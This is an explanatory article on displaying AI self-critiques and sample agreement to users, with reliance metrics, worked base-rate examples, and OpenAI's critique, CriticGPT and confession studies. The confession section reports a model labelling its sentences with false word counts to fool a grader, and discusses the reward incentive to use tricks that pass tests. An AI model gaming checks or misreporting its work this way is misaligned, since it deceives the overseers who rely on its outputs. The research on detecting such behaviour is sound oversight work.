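# Showing AI self-critiques and disagreement among sampled answers to users

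## What the two kinds of cue are and when they can help

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers in the same fluent and confident style as right ones, so the wording is little help to someone who doesn't already know the subject. Researchers and companies have therefore tried showing a cue beside the answer, meaning information about how likely the answer is to be wrong. One cue is a self-critique, a model's written statement of the flaws in its own answer. Another is sample agreement. The system gives the same model the same prompt several times, independently, and shows what share of the resulting answers, or samples, support a given answer or claim.

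Suppose someone asks a chatbot in which year the Australian parliament first met in Canberra. The screen might show any of the following.

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 1927 |
| The answer with a self-critique | 1927. Critique: Canberra was founded in 1913, so parliament must have met there earlier than 1927. |
| Five samples | 1927, 1913, 1927, 1927, 1913 |

Parliament did first meet there in 1927, so both cues cast doubt on a right answer. The critique contains a false flaw, which is a reported problem that does not exist. A user who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell that the cues are misleading, and would see much the same screen if the answer were wrong. Whether the cues help depends on how often they appear with wrong answers and with right ones, and on how users respond to them.

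### Why a model varies its answers and can criticise them

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives 1927 a probability of 60% and 1913 the other 40%, five samples will all agree only about 9% of the time. If it gives 1927 a probability of 95%, they will all agree about 77% of the time. Agreement measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. This is related to whether the answer is true, but the samples would agree just as often if the model gave 1913 the 95% instead.

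A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable piece of text, but answers can still vary. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which piece the software picks when two are almost equally probable.

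Self-critique rests on the idea that judging a finished answer can be easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace this to several causes. Facts can be easier to recognise than to recall, as with a name in a list, and many computational problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then changed the facts, the models gave the new answer but also kept confirming the old one, which suggests that a self-check may let an outdated answer through.

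Similar evidence comes from mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models were right more often when judging the steps of their own solutions than when writing them. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes.

The advantage is not reliable, though. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) gave models a fictitious colleague's radiation-dose calculations, which left out a necessary correction for distance. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the colleague's final number. GPT-6 Luna applied it in 17 of its 20 but accepted at least 16 of 20 faulty worksheets.

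### Overreliance, underreliance and their measures

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A cue that reduces overreliance can easily increase underreliance, so lower trust is not in itself a success. For example, if a user would accept 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a general warning makes them reject one in ten at random, they will on average avoid 2 errors but also reject 8 right answers. Trust and overreliance have both fallen, but the user is better off only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

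Real warnings may do little to change how people use AI advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. They also cover a study in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

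Experiments therefore need to record separately how people respond to right advice and to wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to do this. In 20 of them, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. This design provides three measures.

- The switch fraction covers every case in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the participant changed to the AI's answer.
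- RAIR, short for relative AI reliance, covers the cases in which the participant began wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the participant adopted the right advice.
- RSR, relative self-reliance, covers the cases in which the participant began right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the participant kept the right answer.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines RAIR and RSR case by case and credits them to Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who judged advice perfectly would score 1 on each. Someone who always gives in to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while someone who never gives in scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR.

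The switch fraction alone does not show how well people judge an AI's advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Among those who saw a single AI, the average switch fraction was 0.54, the RAIR was 0.59 and the RSR was 0.49. Since the question had only two possible answers, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only slightly more often when it was right (59%) than when it was wrong (51%).

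RAIR and RSR also leave out some errors. Suppose the participant and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the participant keeps it. RSR excludes this case because the advice changed nothing, but an ordinary count of overreliance includes it. A cue might still have led the participant to correct the answer, so researchers studying cues have reason to report plain error counts too.

### Two conditions for a useful cue

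A cue has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and users have to respond to it in proportion to what it tells them. The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers on which samples disagree, and *f* the share of right answers on which they disagree. The chance that an answer with disagreement is wrong is then

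*eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Suppose that samples disagree on 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 1,000 from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with disagreement | 120 of 200 | 12 of 20 |
| Right answers with disagreement | 120 of 800 | 147 of 980 |
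| Chance of error where samples disagree | 50% | 7.5% |
| Chance of error where samples agree | 10.5% | about 1% |

When the weaker model's sampled answers disagree, its answer is wrong about half the time, so the disagreement deserves attention. For the better model, the same cue flags about twelve right answers for each wrong one. For half of the better model's flagged answers to be wrong, the share of right answers that trigger the cue would have to fall from 15% to about 1.2%.

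Actual checkers have this problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested AI models on genuine bibliographic references and on fabricated or altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the bad references and 5% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were bad, only about 16% of its flags would be correct, and no other independent checker in the test did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the bad references but also 16% of the genuine ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The five best checkers in Nusrat's tests caught at least 96.7% of planted errors with at most 4% false alarms. If 1% of calculations were wrong, a checker with exactly those rates would still raise about four false alarms for each real error.

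A check that reliably exposes an error is worth making when the chance of error multiplied by the harm the error would do exceeds the burden of checking. At a 50% chance of error, the harm must be more than twice the burden. At 7.5%, it must be more than about thirteen times the burden. Rejecting the better model's flagged answers outright would be a bad policy, but checking them could be a good one, because a user who checked only those 159 answers would find 12 of the 20 errors.

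People may find that hard to keep up. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one of its studies, they typically missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. A reader who has opened a dozen false alarms in a row is in a similar position.

Better average results also do not prove that users are responding in proportion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When most advice is right, people who follow it more often will make more correct decisions even if they are no better at spotting errors.

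The worked example holds the 60% and the 15% fixed as the model improves, but in practice both change. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models from 2025 answered each hard science question 50 times. If agreement below 80% counts as disagreement, the published figures imply that gpt-4.1-mini's samples disagreed for roughly half of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones. For the larger gpt-4.1, the shares were under a third and about a sixth. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate on these questions, and when at least 80% of its samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time.

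Step-by-step reasoning has a related effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. The models were also wrong much less often, but their remaining errors were harder to notice from disagreement. A display tuned on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

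### Where the second view comes from

The easiest way to get a second view is to have the same model answer again or criticise its answer. This adds no new knowledge, and repetition can't expose a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. A system can instead use a critic model, which developers have trained or prompted to find flaws in its own or another model's answers. Training can make a critic check more thoroughly than the original model would, but also report more flaws that don't exist. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 160 items flagged by an AI verifier, which confirmed only 59 as true hallucinations and found that 75 were the verifier's mistakes. Items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real hallucinations more often (56%) than those flagged in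 just one (26%).

The remaining option is to ask a different model, as an AI panel does when it shows several advisers' answers together. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation for two models judging the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of those claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

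*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims, and the second model would object to 80% of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, both accept 8%, and the second model objects to only 60% of the first one's mistakes. When both accept a false claim, the user sees them agree and gets no warning.

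Such correlations are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. This happened more with models from the same developer and with more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

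Choosing a second model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read verdicts from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula accounts for this, because a model from another family may share fewer of the first model's errors but make more errors of its own.

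## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with self-critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first large test of whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a rater who overlooks a flaw rewards it, so the model can learn to write answers that look good but contain errors people tend to miss. The researchers hoped to improve training by using critiques to help raters notice such errors. Their participants were therefore paid evaluators looking for flaws, whereas an ordinary user is usually deciding whether to rely on an answer.

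### How the model learned to write critiques

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. In one example, the model's summary placed a story about a king named Steve in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game setting, because the story takes place inside Minecraft.

OpenAI hired contractors by the hour, all fluent in English and most native speakers. They first wrote questions and summaries for more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. The contractors then judged whether the model's summaries had flaws, critiqued those that did, and wrote improved versions. Finally, they judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful.

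The researchers trained one model on all of these tasks together, so the model that wrote a summary could also criticise it. The model could also estimate the probability that an answer has a flaw (the critiqueability score) and the probability that a critique is valid and useful (the helpfulness score).

When asked for a critique, the model had to write one even if the summary was perfect. For a question about Bach's motets, it gave its own answer a low critiqueability score of 0.178 but still produced three complaints, including that the answer should explain what "a cappella" means. A contractor marked all three as unhelpful. In another sample, the summary used "principals" instead of "principles". Three of the model's critiques corrected the word, but one suggested adding an "l" and another suggested adding an "a".

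### What the evaluators found

For the main experiment, the researchers chose longer texts than those used in training and collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one as good as they could make it and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six evaluators who had not seen the text then worked on each question, two for each summary, one with critiques from the model and one without. They had to list as many flaws as they could while reading only as much of the text as they needed. Those with critiques saw up to eight, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click.

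Evaluators who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws. The number rose for all three kinds of summary, although the paper's text gives no separate figure for the ordinary human-written ones. The main results for the other two kinds follow.

| Summary | Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Summaries in which evaluators reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
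| Model-written | Average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberately misleading | Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Deliberately misleading | Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The increase was largest for minor flaws and complaints about missing information, but evaluators also reported more major and critical flaws. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Seeing critiques didn't noticeably change how long they took. In an earlier trial, evaluators reported an average of 0.74 flaws with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

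### Finding more flaws and judging answers better

An evaluator who reports more flaws may be accepting more false ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one, and for most summaries they had no independent way to tell the two apart. They partly addressed this by using misleading summaries in which contractors had planted flaws. Those contractors checked the evaluators' reports and considered 71% of the reported flaws valid when evaluators had help, against 73% when they did not. Although this share barely changed, evaluators with help reported more flaws in total, so these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

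The planted flaws also test for only one kind of mistake, accepting a bad summary. Every misleading summary was bad, so an evaluator who believed every plausible complaint had no good summary to wrongly reject. The experiment shows that critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed, which should reduce overreliance, but it didn't measure underreliance. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9, which could reflect better judgement, greater harshness or both.

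The researchers had first tried to measure judgement more directly. They asked evaluators to choose between answers and compared each person's choices with the combined verdict of five people working without help. Critiques written by humans made individual evaluators significantly more accurate. The model's critiques led to a smaller improvement that could have been chance, and the researchers dropped this design because it needed much more labelling to detect an effect. The well-known result is therefore about finding flaws, and the evidence that the same model's critiques improved judgement is weak.

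The summaries were also fairly easy to check, so help could make little difference. Critiques might help more on tasks that people could not assess unaided, but those people would also be less able to tell when a claimed flaw was not real.

### Larger models wrote better critiques of harder answers

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability. Evaluators found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models' summaries. The larger models' flaws were also harder to criticise. Among summaries in which people had found a flaw, the same critic was less likely to write a helpful critique of a larger model's summary than of a smaller model's.

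Even so, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, because their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of the job. The best model's critiques were still helpful much less often than people's. On four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the pattern was less consistent. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs instead of imitating examples.

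As answers improve, a display that always includes a critique will more often show one for an answer that has no flaws. A system could use the critiqueability score to decide when to show a critique, but then the user depends on that score being right.

### The gaps between generating, discriminating and critiquing

The same paper examines whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. It distinguishes three abilities: writing an answer (generation), telling whether an answer is flawed (discrimination), and naming a flaw that a person can check and confirm (critiquing). For discrimination, the model gives the answer a critiqueability score.

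To compare these abilities on one scale, the researchers used each to produce an answer and measured how good the result was:

1. For generation, take one answer from the model.
2. For discrimination, take two answers and keep the one that the model scores as less likely to be flawed.
3. For critiquing, take two answers and have the model criticise both. A person then checks whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious confirmed flaw is kept.

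Suppose that half of a model's answers are good. Among pairs of answers, a quarter contain two good ones, half contain one good and one bad, and a quarter contain two bad ones. If the model always scores good answers above bad ones, choosing the higher-scored answer in each pair gives a good answer 75% of the time. Now suppose the model's critiques expose a real flaw in only 60% of bad answers and never mislead the person checking them. In a mixed pair, the person picks the good answer when the critique exposes the bad one and guesses otherwise, so they choose correctly 80% of the time. Selecting by critique therefore gives a good answer in 65% of all pairs.

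In this example, discrimination beats generation by 25 points and critiquing beats generation by 15. The researchers call the 10-point difference between discrimination and critiquing the CD gap. It represents flaws that the model can detect but doesn't explain well enough for a person to act on.

The researchers also measured how often a selected answer beat an ordinary one. The win rate from choosing the best of *N* answers is at most 1 − 1/(2*N*), or 75% for two. With two answers, a perfect judge keeps the comparison answer half of the time, which counts as a draw (half a win), and replaces it with a better one the other half.

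Both discrimination and critiquing usually beat generation, so the models had some ability to recognise their own poor answers. In summarisation, discrimination also beat critiquing. Larger models wrote better critiques, but this gap stayed about the same size, so they came no closer to expressing everything they could detect. People chose better answers when they could check eight critiques per answer instead of one, but their choices still seemed to fall short of those based on the model's own score.

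Among the artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions, meaning that critiquing did better on those two. The method gives critiquing an advantage, because something outside the model checks each critique but not the critiqueability score. For example, a model can guess which digit of a sum is wrong, and the checker will discard the bad guesses.

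A positive gap can occur even when the model has no specific objection to withhold. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws without having found a flaw in this one. Either way, a user who sees only the written critique gets less information than the model could provide, and may even be reassured if the critique of a bad answer is trivial. Showing the score as well would pass on more of the warning, though the user couldn't tell from the number alone what to check.

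### Whether later models recognise their own errors

These results came from models that predate ChatGPT and learned only by imitation. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested critiques on mathematics, code and factual questions and found that self-critique was especially hard, even for the best models of the time. Critiques were also less accurate on questions where the model's sampled answers disagreed more, which was already a sign of possible error. Having models check their own answers to mathematics problems before presenting them still cut errors by 9.55% on average.

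Later research has looked at why models miss their own errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed an identical mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and let the model continue. If the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would typically correct it, but the same model might leave the statement alone in its own reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

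The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason step by step. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable commercial model from 2025.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that these models had the knowledge to correct many of the planted errors. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training data. In several common datasets of example conversations, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while in two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 of them, respectively.

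Errors that models make naturally are harder to catch. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Asking for a critique as if someone else had written the answer might therefore help a little, but most of these errors would remain. The medical-physics tests described earlier also found lapses in 2026 models, although the faulty work in those tests came from a fictitious colleague.

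A convincing account of an error is also poor evidence that a model can avoid it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on matching texts to authors of different ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions, but the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The models had already been given the correct matches when they wrote these explanations, so this was easier than finding an error unaided.

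Whether a model admits a failure can also change from one training run to the next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small open model 20 times on a number puzzle, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In other runs, tiny rounding differences during training alone produced a similar spread. Larger models also varied widely in how often they admitted failure, though their success rates varied more as well.

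When a model did not report its error, Feng and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed the error or detected it. They reduced the variation by discouraging the model from drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, but this made the smallest models worse at the puzzles. An update to a product that shows self-critiques could leave accuracy unchanged but change how often the model warns users.

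### Training models to confess

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also became more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

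In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with those numbers though their real lengths differed, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty might be the easiest strategy. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick earns more reward on average. But in the confession, the model can point to the trick. Even if a false denial would fool the grader half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. In the word-count experiment, the grader got worse at spotting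 failures in the answers during training, but the confessions became almost perfectly accurate.

This argument is strongest for admissions, which point to something a grader can check. A report that nothing went wrong is about as hard to verify as the answer itself.

OpenAI reported an average false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the share of all answers in which the model broke an instruction and didn't confess, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. A rate of 4.4% would mean that the model confessed to 89% of its violations if it broke instructions in 40% of answers, but only 56% if it broke them in 10%.

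Nearly all the misses occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confession training can therefore lead a model to report more of the mistakes it detects, but it does little to reveal factual errors the model has not detected. A model that wrongly gave 1913 as the year parliament first met in Canberra would probably report that it had answered the question as asked. Barak and colleagues add that the fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

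OpenAI presented confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosing models. In December 2025, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is teaching AI models to 'confess' when they hallucinate* that confessions were not available to ChatGPT users. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes an experiment in which people read a confession beside an answer and decided whether to trust the answer.

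## CriticGPT: critiques of computer code

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The aim, as in OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries, was to help paid contractors judge answers used in training. Code is well suited to testing critiques because people can often check whether a reported bug is real by running the program or reading the documentation. CriticGPT found many bugs that people missed, but it also reported flaws that did not exist.

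### How OpenAI trained the critic

Ordinary answers make poor training material for a critic. Many contain no serious bug, and a contractor rating a critique may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critique missed something worse. OpenAI therefore had contractors plant bugs, in a process it called tampering:

1. A contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written, to introduce a subtle bug.
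2. The contractor described the bug as if they had just found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.
4. They compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated whether each one reported the planted bug, missed a serious problem, or contained a trivial complaint or a false flaw, and how good it was overall.
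5. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings, and then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry referred to the same list. The altered code still runs, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

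Contractors could easily tell whether a critique had found a bug they had planted themselves. Raters also agreed more about this than about a critique's other qualities. Critics trained without the altered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

### Trading missed bugs against false flaws

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to report a flaw that doesn't exist. OpenAI used a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to adjust this tradeoff without retraining the critic.

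Each comment in a critique is attached to a quoted piece of the code. The search makes the model start a quotation, so it has to comment on something even if the code is correct. The model writes four versions, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model extend each of these with another comment, in four different ways, and repeats the process. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

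reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose the search chooses between critiques with one, three and five comments, and their reward scores are 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8. With no length bonus, it picks the shortest. With a bonus of 0.3 per comment, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and 2.3, so it picks the middle one. With a bonus of 0.5 per comment, they are 2.5, 3.1 and 3.3, so it picks the longest. Now suppose these three settings gave the following results on 100 programs, each with one serious bug.

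| Length bonus | Comments per program | Serious bugs found | False flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 80 | 150 |

Going from one comment to three yields 20 more bugs and 50 more false flaws, or 2.5 false flaws for each extra bug. Going from three to five yields only 10 more bugs and 90 more false flaws, or nine for each extra bug. If dismissing a false flaw takes ten minutes, each extra bug comes with 25 minutes of wasted checking in the first case and 90 in the second.

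McAleese and colleagues tried four length bonuses, which gave averages of two to five comments, and used the one that averaged four as the default. They did not know which balance would be best for training. The best setting for a user would also depend on how quickly they could dismiss a false flaw.

### Four comparisons

The researchers first compared CriticGPT with human reviewers, who were contractors who helped train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The reviewers could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On code with planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues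 attribute this mainly to people making fewer comments, but also to the difficulty of the bugs and people's unfamiliarity with some of the software.

The next comparison gave people CriticGPT's help. The table shows the results for naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had produced without any tampering.

| Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone and a person alone | 62.8% |
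| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone and ChatGPT alone | 62.7% |

The widely quoted figure of 63% is a preference rate for critiques, where 50% would mean no preference, not the share of bugs CriticGPT found. The 60% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which says that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", is also a preference rate. Compared with CriticGPT alone, people working with it reported fewer false flaws and trivial complaints, but they were no more likely to cover all the serious problems.

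CriticGPT's lead over people was much smaller for natural bugs than for planted ones. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to spot. They came from answers in which a contractor had already pointed out a clear problem, so they did not include errors that people tend to overlook, where help would be most valuable. The planted bugs were harder to spot, but people had invented them, and they may differ from a model's own mistakes. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs and learned not to mention many kinds of error that were rare among them.

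Finally, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave answers rated "flawless" a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

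These two percentages don't cover the same answers. The 24% includes only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it could exceed 6% just because CriticGPT had picked out the more doubtful answers. There was also no independent record of the real errors, so a reported flaw that was convincing but false could count as a discovery. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor did not confirm a substantial problem.

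None of these comparisons measured whether critiques helped people tell correct code from incorrect code. McAleese and colleagues tested this with programming-contest problems. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to sample many solutions to find correct ones, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the failed ones in a single attempt. The critic was an early version without the search method, so a stronger one might have helped.

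### How often false flaws appeared and who removed them

CriticGPT reported nonexistent flaws and made trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. The teams did so less often than CriticGPT but more often than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT's rate was "still quite high" in absolute terms. Both test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so they don't measure how often CriticGPT would report a serious bug in correct code.

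Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started with its comments already in their form. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added their own. The final critiques had fewer false flaws than CriticGPT's but more than those by people working alone, which suggests that the contractors caught some false flaws and missed others. They were experienced programmers who had plenty of time and could test claims. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made mistakes in rating answers after seeing false flaws, but does not say how often.

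An example in the paper shows how hard it can be to tell real flaws from false ones. A person wrote two short functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT warned in one comment that the code imported its encryption library under a name that an older, insecure library also used. In another, it warned that the code discarded a tag needed to detect tampering with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments describes a false flaw, but they don't say which. Both warnings sound plausible to a reader who doesn't know the libraries.

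### What a false flaw costs someone who cannot check

OpenAI later built an automatic reviewer for Codex, its coding assistant. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of showing a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that half of the comments are correct and that each correct one saves an hour. A developer who can reliably check a comment in ten minutes saves an average of 30 minutes per comment and spends 10 checking, for a net gain of 20. Another user can't check the comments and makes every suggested change. If each change to correct code takes 80 minutes to repair, this user saves an average of 30 minutes per comment but loses 40 to repairs, for a net loss of 10. The developer benefits if more than one comment in six is correct, while the other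 user benefits only if more than four in seven are. Ignoring every comment would avoid the damage, but the user would then get nothing from the critique.

Checking critiques can take even experts a lot of work. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several occasions when a comment from Codex seemed wrong and an hour of investigation showed it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't their own.

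Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling a change as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. A critique that proposes a complicated repair may therefore be especially risky for a user who can't test it.

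### Why tests need answers with known flaws

Researchers need answers that contain a known error to measure missed flaws, and answers that experts have confirmed to be correct to measure false flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets with both correct and flawed reasoning.

| Dataset | Material | Verified items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | 222 |
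| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to difficult science questions | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to problems that apply theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether a program is correct | 1,266 |
| CELS | Answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | About 4,000 sentences |

Experts recorded where the errors were or what was wrong, although the basic version of the Python set lacks these explanations. The explanations matter because a critic can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason, such as by blaming a harmless line of code and missing the line that makes the program fail. If an experiment recorded only the verdict, this critique would count as a success, but a user who followed it would change the harmless line and keep the bug.

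Recchia and colleagues found that models were often better at telling whether reasoning was flawed than at naming the flaw. On three of the datasets, GPT-4o fell much further behind other models at naming errors than at detecting them. The hardest test used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but gave a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts in only 26%. Experts often disagreed on this task, so some of the failures may reflect ambiguity. Still, the result suggests that even skilled programmers can miss a faulty reason when it supports the right conclusion.

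### Anchoring on a critique

People who see a suggestion before forming their own view often stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Even an accurate critique can have this effect by drawing attention away from flaws it doesn't mention.

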